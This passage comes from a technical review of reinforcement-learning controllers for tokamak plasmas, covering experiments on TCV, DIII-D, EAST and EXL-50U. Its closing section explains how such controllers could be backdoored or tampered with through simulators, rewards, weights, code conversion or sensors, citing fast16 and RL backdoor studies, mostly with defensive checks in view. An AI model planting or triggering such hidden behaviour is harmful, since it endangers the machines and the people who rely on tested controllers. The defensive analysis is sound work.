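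For the next two networks, the researchers used measured temperature and density profiles, multiplied them by a random factor of up to 4, and kept them constant throughout each episode. They also increased the number of starting states from 119 to 2,230. The new networks kept the shape within about 1.5 cm of the target and the centre within 1 cm. Changes in heating power and frozen fuel pellet injections no longer visibly affected the centre or the X-point.

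Better coverage of pressure had fixed the drift towards the wall, but the height of the X-point was still off by about 4 cm in most cases, compared with 0.4 cm for its horizontal position. These figures come from the last 100 milliseconds of control in 11 discharges with the same target. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the height error to the current near the plasma's edge, which the training did not reproduce exactly.

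### When sensors are missing or read differently

The 2025 networks could each hold only one plasma shape and needed a fixed set of sensors. Sorokin and colleagues trained a single network to move between shapes even when some sensors were missing. They selected 120 varied target shapes from more than 329,000 past DIII-D plasma states and changed the target every quarter of a second during training. In each episode, they also disabled about 30% of the magnetic probes and flux loops at random and replaced each missing reading with that sensor's average.

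This rate suited the machine, where 33 of 114 sensors were unavailable. In simulations with those 33 sensors switched off, the network had an average shape error of 4.1 cm. The error was 3.4 cm for a network trained with exactly those sensors missing, and 5.4 cm for one trained with only 10% of sensors missing. Networks trained with 50% or 70% missing lost the X-point shape for some targets.

Sorokin and colleagues then tested the network on DIII-D. In one discharge it moved the X-point inwards by 5 cm, as commanded. Its average shape errors on the machine were 2.6 to 3.4 cm, lower than in simulations of the same tests. But in another discharge, the X-point was 6.9 cm from its target on average, compared with 1.0 cm in NSFsim and 2.8 cm in GSevolve, an independent simulator.

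The cause may be a constant offset in DIII-D's magnetic readings. The conventional reconstruction code compensates for such an offset, but the network receives the raw readings and was not trained on data containing one. This explanation is tentative because the X-point error was only 2.8 cm in a nearly identical discharge with the plasma 2.5 cm further in, and a constant offset does not obviously account for the difference.

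Training with missing sensors also offers limited protection against false readings. The training replaced each missing signal with a harmless average, but a faulty sensor can give a plausible value that causes the controller to push the plasma the wrong way. The same sensors were also missing throughout each episode, so the network was never trained on a sensor that fails mid-discharge.

### Comparisons with conventional controllers

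Learned controllers have not been consistently more accurate than conventional ones. Sorokin and colleagues ran both in GSevolve for the discharge with the large X-point error. DIII-D's usual shape controller, which engineers had tuned for this particular plasma, had a shape error of 1.9 cm, compared with 4.5 cm for the network. However, the network could handle many shapes and missing sensors without retuning.

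The best comparison of a learned controller with a conventional one on a real machine comes from EXL-50U. ENN's network controlled only the coil that corrects the plasma's height. The usual PID controller ran that coil before and after the network did, and conventional systems handled everything else. Xing and colleagues report stable control in more than ten discharges and give detailed results for seven. For each of these seven, they compared the last 100 milliseconds under PID control with the first 100 milliseconds under the network.

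Both controllers kept the average height error between 1 and 5 mm in most cases. The network used less voltage in all seven discharges, although it was not rewarded for doing so. One possible reason is that a PID controller's derivative term reacts strongly to sensor noise.

The seven discharges do not show whether the network could improve control where the PID controller performs poorly. Plasmas with an X-point on EXL-50U often oscillate by about 5 cm under PID control, but in these discharges the PID controller was accurate to a few millimetres. The two controllers also ran one after the other, so the plasma could have changed in between.

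Results were also mixed when Xing and colleagues trained a network on one discharge and tested it on a simulation of another. The network settled faster than the PID controller and used about a third less voltage, but its accumulated error, with later errors weighted more heavily, was about twice as large. Adding an integral term to the network cut this error to less than half the PID controller's.

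### A coil overload on EAST

The experiments on EAST, a Chinese tokamak with superconducting coils, show what can happen when training leaves out a hardware limit. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux Scheme on Superconductor Tokamak*, by Wang and Wang, describes a network that sent voltage commands to the shaping coils 1,000 times a second. The University of Science and Technology of China and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Plasma Physics developed the network. A PID controller held the plasma for the first 3 seconds, and a separate system controlled the fast coils throughout.

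The network quickly reduced the errors it inherited at the handover and then kept the shape error to about 2 cm. It had been performing well by the measures in its reward, but after 2.06 seconds the current in one coil exceeded 12.5 kA, and a protection system ended the discharge.

Wang and Wang blame the failure on data unlike anything in the training, but the controller's design suggests a more specific explanation. The network's inputs were the plasma current error, the magnetic field at the X-point and eight measures of the boundary, each with its recent history, but not the coil currents. The reward penalised abrupt changes in voltage but not high currents, so the network lacked both the information and the training to stay below the limit. The failure also came just after the 2 seconds that the training had simulated, although this may be a coincidence.

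The TCV and DIII-D networks did receive coil currents as inputs. On TCV, the penalty for crossing operating limits also covered these currents.

On EAST, the researchers kept the network and changed its inputs instead. They rescaled the X-point signals and filtered out slow changes, which presumably stopped the network from raising a coil current for seconds to correct a small, persistent error. In one of the next discharges, the network stayed in control until the plasma current had fallen to about 75 kA, when a different coil exceeded its limit. In another, it completed the whole discharge. The changes also made the X-point less accurate, with an error in the magnetic field there 3.5 times as large as in the first discharge. Wang and Wang call the solution provisional.

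A network on EAST also worked outside its training conditions. It had trained only on plasmas with a current of about 250 kA, yet it held one at 350 kA in steady conditions, with its shape error rising to 5.2 cm. A more recent paper, by Zhang and colleagues (2026), concerns controlling the shape of EAST's plasma under large transient disturbances. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026), a simulated study of EAST's ramp-up, lists that paper among the demonstrations of learned magnetic control.

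### Why simulation and reality differ

Two problems in these experiments are easy to confuse. A simulation gap occurs when the simulator is wrong about conditions that the training covered. Operation outside the training conditions occurs when the plasma or the machine enters a state that the network never trained on. The X-point errors on DIII-D were mostly a simulation gap, while the coil overload on EAST was mostly operation outside the training conditions. The drift towards the wall on DIII-D involved both, because the simulated plasmas cooled in a way that the heated real plasma did not.

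These problems need different remedies. Training the network on a wider range of plasmas helps if the simulator represents those plasmas correctly. If the simulator uses the wrong value for a sensor offset, more training with that value improves the network's control only in simulation.

Simulators also leave things out because a network needs hundreds of thousands of practice steps or more, and each step has to be calculated quickly. Designers can partly compensate by training the network to avoid conditions that the simulator represents badly. On TCV, for example, a power supply could get stuck at zero output when the current in its coil changed direction. Degrave and colleagues penalised coil currents near zero instead of simulating this fault, and the network learned to apply enough voltage for the current to pass through zero quickly.

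Another approach is to learn the simulator from past discharges, as *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) does for a Chinese machine. Such a model runs quickly and includes effects that a physics model might omit. However, Zhu, Li and colleagues write in *A Review of Reinforcement Learning Applications in Tokamak Controlled Nuclear Fusion* that its errors accumulate over long simulations and that it performs poorly in new conditions. Degrave and colleagues point out that it also has little data to learn from when operators want a shape the machine has never produced. A new power plant would have no past discharges to learn from.

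An ordinary discharge can also take a network outside its training conditions. This happened in the EXL-50U discharge described earlier when the plasma current began to ramp down, halfway through the network's 200 milliseconds in control. The seven comparisons with PID control cover only the first 100 milliseconds, so their errors of 1 to 5 mm do not include the ramp-down.

### What the networks controlled, and for how long

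The errors in this table are not directly comparable, because the experiments used different targets and measured errors in different ways.

| Machine | Who trained the network | What it commanded | Conventional control that remained | Time in control | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCV (2022) | DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center | All 19 control coils | Plasma formation before the handover | About 0.9 s in the basic test | Shape: 0.65–1.6 cm |
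| DIII-D (2025) | Next Step Fusion | 18 shaping coils | Plasma formation; a fast vertical loop, which the team switched off during one discharge | 3 s in the discharge with the loop switched off | Shape: about 1.5 cm after retraining |
| EAST | University of Science and Technology of China and the Institute of Plasma Physics | Shaping coils | PID control for the first 3 s; fast coils throughout | 2.06 s before the coil overload; later, to the end of a discharge | Shape: 1.0–5.2 cm |
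| EXL-50U (2026) | ENN | One coil for vertical position | PID control before and after; all other systems | 0.2 s in the most detailed case | Height: usually 1–5 mm |

In every case, a conventional controller started the plasma. The networks on EAST and EXL-50U also depended on conventional control while they were running, so those experiments do not show that a network could run all the magnets alone. The TCV experiment comes closest to showing this, but TCV is a small machine.

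### How far this is from running a power plant

These controllers are far from ready to run a power plant. ITER's planned flat-top of 300 to 500 seconds is at least 100 times as long as the 3-second run on DIII-D, and a plant would have to operate reliably for years. None of these experiments produced significant fusion power, which would add a source of heat that the controller does not set directly.

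There have also been too few tests to establish reliability. A controller that fails in one discharge out of ten would still get through ten in a row about 35% of the time. The stable runs on EXL-50U could therefore have come from a controller that fails too often for any plant, and each run covered only a small part of a discharge.

A plant would also have fewer working sensors than a research machine, and its coils would be further from the plasma. Subbotin and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning could help with both problems, because a network can learn to use whatever sensors and coils are available. The DIII-D results with missing sensors give this argument some support. But the network would need a fast and accurate simulator for a plasma that nobody has yet produced, and Subbotin and colleagues regard this as a major obstacle.

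A power plant has an advantage over a research machine because it would run nearly the same plasma every day. Subbotin and colleagues suggest training a network for this narrow range and treating anything outside it as a failure that activates machine protection. Another system would have to detect in time that the plasma has left the range. On DIII-D, the plasma's centre stayed on target while its boundary drifted towards the wall, so such a system would have to monitor much more than the plasma's position. Too many false alarms would also be a problem, since stopping a large plasma abruptly puts heavy loads on the machine.

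Degrave and colleagues trained their controllers with penalties for conditions associated with disruptions, but they state that the controllers "are not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions". For a tokamak that cannot tolerate certain disruptions, they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock.

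## Learned controllers that steer heating and shutdown

Heating and gas change the plasma more slowly than the magnets do, so a learned controller that steers heating and gas has more time for each decision, but the physics is harder to simulate. *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* (Wang, So and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Grad-Shafranov equation gives the plasma's shape quickly, but that the most detailed simulations of turbulence, which carries heat out of the plasma, take millions of processor-hours for a single steady state. Designers therefore often train these controllers against a predictor, a model fitted to past discharges or to simpler simulations, and the controller learns any mistakes the predictor makes.

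### How PACMAN turns measurements into requests

Physicists at Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory built PACMAN so that several learned models could share DIII-D's measurements and actuators. They released the design in November 2025 and published it in the journal *Nuclear Fusion* in 2026, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026). Each PACMAN cycle has four stages and typically takes about 20 milliseconds.

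The input stage collects the latest measurements and checks them for errors. It can flag a reconstruction that failed to converge, a temperature at or below zero, or a measurement that is too old. These checks catch missing or impossible data, but a density reading that is 10% too high would pass them.

The model stage turns the measurements into estimates or predictions, such as the probability of a tearing mode. Models in this stage run separately and cannot use each other's outputs, so none has to wait for another. A model does not run if an essential measurement has failed.

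The controller stage converts these results into requests for heating, gas or a plasma shape. Some controllers only compare a probability with a threshold, while others solve an optimisation problem. The output stage then checks for conflicting requests, applies the final minimum and maximum values, and passes the requests to the Level 2 algorithms.

Because the stages are separate, researchers can add a model without rewriting the rest. Installing the first model took months and the second took a couple of days, according to *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026).

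### Five experiments on DIII-D

*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* describes five experiments with PACMAN. The cycle times in the table are the ones the researchers aimed for.

| Purpose | What the controller set | Time to run the model | Cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the pressure and create an internal heat barrier | Beam and microwave power | 0.8 ms | 50 ms |
| Avoid tearing modes | Aim of the microwaves | 0.6 ms | Under 10 ms |
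| Predict bursts of energy from the plasma's edge | Nothing; another algorithm used the prediction | 0.2 ms | 2 ms |
| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Beam power | 0.65 ms | About 5 ms |
| Control density and rotation from centre to edge | Beam power and torque, microwave power, gas | 15 ms | 20 ms |

The first experiment gave a neural network the most authority. A policy trained by reinforcement learning fully determined the heating, subject only to fixed limits on each actuator. It was trained on RAPTOR, a physics simulator of how temperature and current evolve inside the plasma. One network estimated whether the plasma had an internal barrier, a layer that holds heat unusually well. Its output selected one of three policy networks, which then requested power from the microwaves, the beams aimed at the plasma's centre and the beams aimed away from it.

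A wrong estimate of the barrier would let the wrong policy control the heating. Plasmas with such a barrier can disrupt with little warning, so a controller that acts every 50 milliseconds might not be able to correct the error in time.

The last two controllers in the table used networks in a more restricted role. The first suppressed waves: a network estimated their strength, and a proportional rule adjusted the beam power. Operators could limit both the power and how fast it changed. The second controlled density and rotation. Its network compressed the measured profiles into about ten numbers, chosen to respond almost linearly to the actuators. An optimiser then calculated the commands that should bring the plasma closest to its target, including the beam torque, the twisting push that makes the plasma rotate.

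### Too slow for height control, and silent when in doubt

Rothstein and colleagues rule out PACMAN for vertical displacement events, which grow too fast in DIII-D for its 20-millisecond cycle. At a growth rate of 100 per second, an uncorrected displacement grows about sevenfold in one cycle. At 400 per second, it would grow about 3,000-fold, so the plasma would hit the wall long before the next command.

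The cycle is long mainly because some measurements and actuators are slow. Some temperature and density profiles, for example, arrive only every 20 milliseconds. Faster networks would not solve this, since four of the five models already run in less than a millisecond.

In PACMAN, a controller calculates no command if its measurements or models return an error. If two controllers send conflicting requests to the same actuator, the output stage sends neither and informs the operators. PACMAN therefore cannot pass on a wrong request by choosing the wrong one of the two.

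Inaction can also be dangerous, as Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge, and can be worse than a bad action. If the temperature measurement failed just as a tearing mode became likely, the tearing-mode controller would stop issuing commands when they were most needed. Under the rule for conflicts, a faulty controller could also block a sound one by making a different request for the same actuator. Operators would know about the conflict, but Rothstein says that even a focused operator takes seconds to respond.

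The developers suggest that a future version could start a preset ramp-down instead of sending no request. They also suggest adding some requests together, so that one controller could set the main beam power and another could make a small correction. Even with both changes, designers would still have to judge which default is safest, because an unnecessary ramp-down can itself end in a disruption.

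### The 2024 experiment on tearing modes

In an earlier DIII-D experiment, *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) used a policy trained against a learned predictor to try to keep the plasma's pressure high without causing a tearing mode. They worked in conditions similar to ITER's planned operation, with a low safety factor and little beam torque, where tearing modes easily lead to disruptions.

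They first trained a neural network on past discharges to predict the plasma 25 milliseconds ahead. Its outputs were the normalised pressure, β_N, and a number between 0 and 1 that they call tearability, T, which rises with the likelihood of a tearing mode. This predictor then took the place of a simulator. In each round of training, the software picked a set of measured profiles from past experiments, the policy chose the heating and shape, and the predictor supplied the values for the reward:

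R = β_N if T < k

R = k − T otherwise

Here k is the highest tearability the designers were willing to accept. With k = 0.5 and a β_N of 2, raising the predicted tearability T from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the reward from 2 to −0.01. Higher pressure therefore increases the reward only while T stays below k.

The policy received profiles of density, temperature, rotation, safety factor and pressure. It set targets for total beam power and upper triangularity, which describes how sharply the top of the plasma's D-shaped cross-section leans towards the centre of the machine. Conventional software then worked out the power of each beam and the coil currents. The policy therefore adjusted the magnetic fields only indirectly, although the US Department of Energy's *AI Tackles Disruptive Tearing Instability in Fusion Plasma* (2025) describes the system as adjusting them.

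In a comparison discharge, a conventional controller held β_N at 2.3 until a large tearing mode appeared after 2.6 seconds. The plasma disrupted half a second later. With the learned controller, the plasma survived to the planned end of the flat-top at both k = 0.5 and k = 0.7.

The most cautious version, with k = 0.2, failed. It kept reducing the beam power until the power reached a minimum that operators had set as a safeguard against the plasma losing its good confinement. The predictor gave 300 milliseconds' warning of the instability, but the controller could not reduce the power any further. Seo and colleagues had left this limit out of the training so, as with the coil overload on EAST, the real machine imposed a restriction that the network had not been trained with.

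One other discharge under the learned controller disrupted after an unrelated loss of control over the plasma current. The result is encouraging because all but one of the session's earlier discharges had disrupted. However, the evidence for each threshold (0.2, 0.5 and 0.7) comes from one discharge described in detail, and a different threshold might have worked better in another plasma.

### Using the predictor as an alarm

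The Princeton group's later tearing-mode controller on PACMAN uses a learned predictor with simple rules instead of a learned policy. If the predicted probability of a tearing mode rises above 10%, one microwave source turns from its usual target to the place where the mode would form. Above 20%, a second source follows, and so on. The microwaves drive current there, which makes the plasma more stable. A filter smooths the probability so that a single bad reading does not redirect the microwaves.

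In *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025) trained the predictor on 6,050 DIII-D discharges, 1,476 of which had tearing modes. They used a method that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients will survive. The predictor scored 0.85 at separating stable from unstable plasmas, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of its correct warnings came more than 500 milliseconds ahead, and the microwaves need about 200 milliseconds to change the plasma.

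In a dedicated experiment of 11 discharges, Farre-Kaga and colleagues counted nine correct predictions, or 82%. With so few discharges, the true rate could plausibly be between about 50% and 98%. In three of the nine, the predictor warned of a tearing mode, the microwaves moved and no mode appeared. Those three plasmas might have stayed free of tearing modes without the change, but discharges under the same conditions had developed them.

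The two failures occurred at a lower plasma current, where a different instability set off the tearing mode. The predictor could not account for this because its designers had excluded the magnetic signals that reveal such instabilities. They had used similar signals to label the training data and did not want the network to depend on them. Excluding the signals was reasonable, but no threshold could make up for the missing information.

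Fixed rules make the controller's response easier to check. An engineer can see the probability at which each microwave source will move, which is much harder to work out for a learned policy. The probability still comes from a neural network. Farre-Kaga and colleagues used Shapley analysis, which divides a prediction among the inputs, to find which inputs influenced it most. In their experiment, these were the central electron temperature and the shape of the rotation profile. This analysis helps physicists recognise an implausible prediction, although a prediction with a plausible explanation can still be wrong.

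### Planning a ramp-down on TCV

Researchers can also use a learned policy to plan part of a discharge before it begins. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, used reinforcement learning to plan how the plasma current, beam power, width and elongation should change during a ramp-down. The policy's only input is time, so its output is a fixed schedule. Operators programmed the schedule into the plasma control system, and no neural network ran on the machine.

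The researchers had data from 442 past discharges. They trained a predictor on 311 and kept 131 to check it. Only five discharges in the data came close to the high-performance plasmas they wanted to ramp down. To make so little data go further, they built the predictor around equations for the plasma's energy and density. For the energy W, the equation has the form

dW/dt = −W/τ + heating − radiation

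where τ is the time for which the plasma keeps its energy. A standard type of formula gives a first value for τ, and a neural network can multiply it only by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25. Other networks estimate radiation and some of the heating.

The reward penalised time, plasma current and stored energy, with much larger penalties for crossing limits on quantities such as density. Each of these larger penalties applied only if more than 5% of the simulated plasmas crossed the limit. This threshold allowed some risk because avoiding every crossing would have made the ramp-down very slow. Crossing a limit does not always cause a disruption, but a power plant would probably need a stricter threshold.

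Before the optimisation, two discharges had disrupted at a current of about 80 kA and an energy of about 4 kJ. The goal was to reach 40 kA and 0.5 kJ, where a disruption does little harm. An early optimised schedule ended in a vertical displacement event after a small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall raised the growth rate of the vertical instability about tenfold. Although the schedule changed slowly, it brought the plasma into a state where the fastest kind of disruption could occur.

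Wang and colleagues then added random gap errors to the training. The new schedules kept the plasma wider, and so closer to the outer wall, which helps stabilise it. In a later discharge with similar gap errors, the growth rate did not rise much, even though the plasma was taller.

For the last test, the researchers raised the initial plasma current by 20%, from 140 to 170 kA. They had no ramp-down data for this plasma and recorded their predictions before the experiment. In one discharge, the measurements mostly fell within the predicted range. In the other, a heating beam failed and a tearing mode was already present. The predictor did not account for either, and the measurements were further from the predictions. Both plasmas still reached the target current without disrupting.

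These results come from only nine discharges, and the team used two of them to fix an old software problem. The stored energy at the end was significantly lower than in earlier discharges. The improvement in plasma current was significant only when the two debugging discharges were excluded. Wang and colleagues note that the best schedules were simple, and that a human expert with the same fast simulator might have found similar ones.

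### A simulated ramp-down for SPARC

Training a controller for SPARC is harder because there are no past discharges to use as data. Wang, So and colleagues ran 481 ramp-down simulations in RAPTOR and used 336 of them to train a faster predictor. They then trained a policy on 2,048 copies of the predictor at once, with random variations in properties such as impurities and heat loss. The policy controlled the plasma's current, heating, fuelling and shape, and had to lower the current from 8.7 MA to below 2 MA.

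The operator can give this policy different limits on eight quantities without retraining it, which is useful on a new machine, where the real limits are uncertain. The policy mostly stayed within the limits when it controlled a plasma in RAPTOR. Near the end, it reduced the current very quickly and slightly exceeded the limit on internal inductance, a measure of how concentrated the current is, which affects control of the plasma's height.

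The researchers also optimised a fixed schedule, which exceeded the same limit by much more than the policy did. The policy did better because it could respond when RAPTOR's plasma differed from the predictor's. Still, they recommend using the policy mainly to produce a library of schedules for different conditions. Engineers could check each schedule in more detailed simulations before using it, but some ability to correct errors during the discharge would be lost.

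The test in RAPTOR was easier than a test on a real machine would be. RAPTOR had produced the data for the predictor, so the two shared many assumptions. For the plasma's density, the researchers used a separate copy of the predictor's own simple equation, with a setting that made the density fall slowly. The success is therefore little evidence of how the policy would cope with density behaviour that the equation leaves out.

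### How a predictor's errors become the policy's errors

A predictor with small errors can still produce a bad policy, because training favors actions that the predictor scores highly, even when those scores are wrong. Suppose a policy can choose among 20 beam powers, each with a true tearing risk of 50%. If the predictor's errors are random and typically 10 percentage points, the lowest of the 20 predictions will be about 31% on average. A policy that picks the beam power with that prediction will seem to reduce the risk by 19 points, but the true risk will still be 50%.

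This example assumes that the errors are independent. In practice, a predictor probably makes similar errors for similar beam powers, which weakens the effect. But a policy that controls several actuators can choose from many more combinations of settings, including some where the predictor may have little data and large errors.

A model that forecasts past discharges accurately can still fail when a learned controller relies on it. *From Forecasting to Feedback* (2026) explains that past discharges show how the plasma behaved under the controllers of the time, while a new policy can take it into states those controllers rarely reached. If the model predicts the wrong state, the policy issues the wrong command, which makes the next prediction worse. The paper contrasts a model that followed a discharge accurately for 1,314 steps with a real discharge that began to drift after a learned controller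 took over from a PID controller. A single discharge cannot establish what caused the drift.

The same problem affects evaluation. Seo and colleagues tested their policy on 1,000 randomly chosen plasma states and found that it reduced tearability in 98.6% of the unstable ones. They calculated these reductions with the same predictor they had used to train the policy. The figure therefore shows that the policy had learned to lower predicted tearability, and only the experiments could show whether real plasmas became more stable.

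Measurement errors add to the uncertainty in estimated tearability. When Seo and colleagues changed the electron temperature by 10% in one discharge, the estimate changed by 10% on average. A 10% change in density changed it by about 20%. The overall trend stayed the same, but errors of this size matter if the policy keeps the plasma just below the tearability threshold.

Training against several predictors is one way to limit these errors. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) describes a policy trained on 25 learned models so that it could not succeed by exploiting one model's mistakes. This works only if the real plasma's behavior falls within the range the models cover. If all 25 lack data on the same condition, they may agree and still be wrong. The researchers also had to evaluate the policy on the learned models, because time on the tokamak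 was limited.

The TCV method limits part of the error by preventing its neural network from changing τ by more than 25%. This excludes wildly wrong values of τ, but it would also exclude the correct value if it lay outside that range.

### Why data may not carry over to another machine

A predictor trained on DIII-D learns about DIII-D's beams, sensors and wall as well as about plasma physics. The same beam power would have a very different effect on a plasma the size of ITER's, and Seo and colleagues note that ITER will also have different sensors and actuators. They checked that ITER's coils could produce a scaled-up version of the shapes their controller requested, but this does not show that the predictor would recognise a tearing mode on ITER.

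Power plants will differ even more. Rothstein (2026), in *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D*, expects intense neutron radiation to degrade their sensors and actuators, and argues for controllers that can tolerate hardware failures.

The most practical answer so far is to raise the plasma current in small steps. Wang, Pau and colleagues suggest that operators of SPARC and ITER could start at low performance, retrain the predictor on each new set of discharges, and then raise the current slightly. On TCV, retraining the predictor and the schedules took less than ten hours on one graphics processor. However, small steps are not always safe. On JET, raising the current by about 15% in one type of high-performance plasma increased the disruption rate from about 20% to about 50%.

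Even data from the same machine can become outdated. DIII-D's large field coils shift slightly between discharges, and The Ritz Herald's *AI Framework Predicts Hardware Shifts in DIII-D Fusion Tokamak* describes a system that predicts these shifts. Updating its networks as new data arrived cut the prediction error by 80% compared with fixed networks. A controller might benefit from similar updates, and PACMAN already lets researchers replace the weights of its wave-detection network during an experimental session. But each update produces an untested network, so engineers would have to choose between a tested controller that is slowly becoming outdated and a current one with less evidence that it works.

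## How a learned controller could be tampered with, and what backdoor experiments show

Each retraining of a learned controller is also a new opportunity to tamper with it. Nobody appears to have published a demonstration of a backdoor in a plasma controller, either on a real tokamak or in simulation, so the evidence comes from experiments on games, simulated machines, small robots and cars. These experiments show that a controller can behave normally in ordinary tests and still contain hidden behaviour. It is much less certain how easily someone could plant such behaviour in a tokamak controller.

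### Insiders, suppliers and intruders

An insider is someone with permission to work on part of the controller, such as a physicist who maintains the simulator or an engineer who loads the network before a discharge. Insiders know the machine and often know what their colleagues check. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) consider a malicious employee who can change the reward and the training environment. The people who use the finished network don't know about the changes.

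Tokamak operators sometimes get their control networks from outside suppliers. Next Step Fusion, for example, trained the DIII-D networks in its own simulator, and DeepMind helped train those used on TCV. There is no sign that either company did anything wrong, but an operator who receives a finished network depends on the supplier's security as well as its honesty. Operators depend in the same way on the suppliers of software libraries and rented computing power.

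An outside intruder has to get in through a network, a stolen password or a poorly protected supplier, and can then do whatever the stolen account allows. Sending a crude wrong command takes little knowledge of plasma physics, but making a change that survives testing takes a lot, so an intruder might need help from someone who knows the machine.

The closest work on nuclear plants concerns fission. *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) describes attempts to tamper with machine-learning models intended for small and advanced reactors. Teams at Georgia Tech and Idaho State University both succeeded, and some of the models then misidentified transients, which are sudden changes in a reactor's operating state. The report's scenarios include a foreign adversary, an insider and a compromised supply chain. However, identifying transients is a very different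 task from correcting an unstable plasma thousands of times a second.

### Points of access, from the simulator to the discharge

People who maintain the simulator or the archive of past discharges could tamper with a controller before training begins by changing how the simulated plasma responds to commands. The network would then learn the wrong response even if the reward and the training code were correct. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) cites research in which an attacker with limited access planted a backdoor through supplied parts of the training environment. Version records would show who changed the simulator, and a second, independent simulator could expose the effect. However, a mismatch alone is weak evidence of tampering, because untampered simulators can also be wrong, as the one for EXL-50U was.

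The reward function is usually a short piece of code written by a small team, so it is the easiest part to review. Someone who altered it could remove a penalty or reward a harmful action in rare conditions. A reviewer could find such a change by comparing the code with the approved version, but might not be able to tell whether it was deliberate. For example, the reward function used on EAST had no penalty for high coil currents, and nobody has suggested that the omission was malicious.

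Training often runs on shared computers, so system administrators and cloud providers may have access as well as the researchers. Someone with this access could alter the examples from which the network learns without changing the code, and most backdoor experiments assume this kind of access. Logs kept on a separate system could reveal the tampering. The team could also repeat the training elsewhere and compare the results, but even two runs without tampering normally produce different weights because training involves random choices. Engineers would have to fix those choices in advance or compare how the two networks behave.

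The finished DIII-D policy has about 38,000 weights, which would fit in a file of roughly 150 kilobytes at ordinary precision. Anyone with write access could edit or replace the file, and *Plan2Cleanse* mentions a method that adds a backdoor to finished weights without training data. A digital signature made straight after training would expose later changes, but not a backdoor already present when the team signed the file.

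Engineers then convert the network into real-time code, as they did on TCV. A dishonest programmer or a compromised conversion tool could add behaviour that is not in the weights. To check for this, engineers can run the original and converted networks on the same recorded measurements and compare their commands. This takes little enough computing to cover thousands of past discharges, but it finds only differences that those measurements trigger.

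Before a discharge, operators load the code and its settings. Someone could, by accident or on purpose, load the wrong version, change a command limit, or use a network with the wrong patch panel arrangement. The same could happen when researchers update a network during an experimental session, as PACMAN allows. The control computer can log what it loads and refuse anything not on an approved list. Requiring two people to approve each change would make it harder for an insider to act alone.

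During the discharge, an attacker could gain access through the sensors, their electronics or the network that connects them. False measurements could activate a backdoor or mislead a sound controller. In either case, an independent sensor could expose the measurements as false.

Most of these checks rely on records, so the person under suspicion must not be able to edit those records. For example, a training log is of little use if the person who trains the network also administers the log.

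### A precedent: the fast16 malware

Stuxnet, the best-known case of industrial sabotage by software, damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran by putting malicious code into the controllers that ran them. An older program called fast16 is a closer precedent for tampering during training, because it corrupted simulations.

The security company SentinelOne described the malware fast16 in April 2026 and dated it to about 2005. According to The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026), a later analysis by Symantec and Carbon Black found that it targeted LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. Fast16 altered only full-scale simulations of explosions, and only when the simulated material's density passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only when an implosion compresses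 it. An engineer simulating a car crash on an infected computer would therefore have noticed nothing wrong.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs* calls Iran a credible target. Paganini (2026), in *Fast16*, reports evidence that the United States may have developed the malware, but neither point is certain.

Fast16 also spread to other computers on the same network, so all of them produced the same false results. Repeating a suspicious calculation on a neighbouring computer would have seemed to confirm the result. A team that wants to check a plasma simulator needs a copy on a separate system, and preferably a second simulator with different code.

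The attackers updated fast16 to work with as many as ten versions of the simulation software. At one point they added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec's researchers suggest that users may have noticed an anomaly and gone back to the older version, and that the attackers then targeted that version too.

Fast16 falsified results for people to read, but a network trained on false simulations has to control a real plasma, where large errors would quickly become obvious. Errors confined to rare conditions would be harder to notice. Fast16 took unusual expertise, and a technical director at Symantec called the level needed in 2005 "mind-blowing". Similar sabotage of a tokamak would more plausibly come from a state than from ordinary criminals.

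### How a backdoor works in reinforcement learning

Researchers first planted backdoors in image classifiers, in 2017. A small patch on a picture could make a classifier give whatever answer the attacker had chosen. In reinforcement learning, the attacker chooses an action instead. If π is a sound policy and π′ is a policy with a backdoor, the attacker wants

π′(s) ≈ π(s) for ordinary inputs s

π′(s with the trigger) ≈ a*

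where a* is the attacker's chosen action. A policy that meets the first condition can pass any test that does not include the trigger. Both conditions can hold at once because a network can learn a harmful association in the same way as a useful one.

An attacker usually needs access twice, once to plant the backdoor and again to make the trigger appear. Fast16, though not a neural network backdoor, avoided the second step because its trigger arose in the simulation itself.

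In early demonstrations with Atari games, the attacker could change the policy's view of the screen directly. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) removed the need for this access in *BACKDOORL*. Their attacker was a dishonest developer who supplied a policy for a simulated two-player contest, such as sumo wrestling, and activated the backdoor through the opponent's movements. The victim's win rate fell by 17% to 37%. Further training weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

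### Results across many simulated tasks

In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 53 backdoors on 11 simulated tasks with three training algorithms. Their attacker could alter what the policy observed and change the replay buffer, which stores the policy's past observations, actions and rewards. The researchers consider this less demanding than earlier assumptions because the attacker does not have to control the training algorithm. The attacker still needs extensive access, which on a tokamak project would require an insider, a supplier or an intruder on the training computers.

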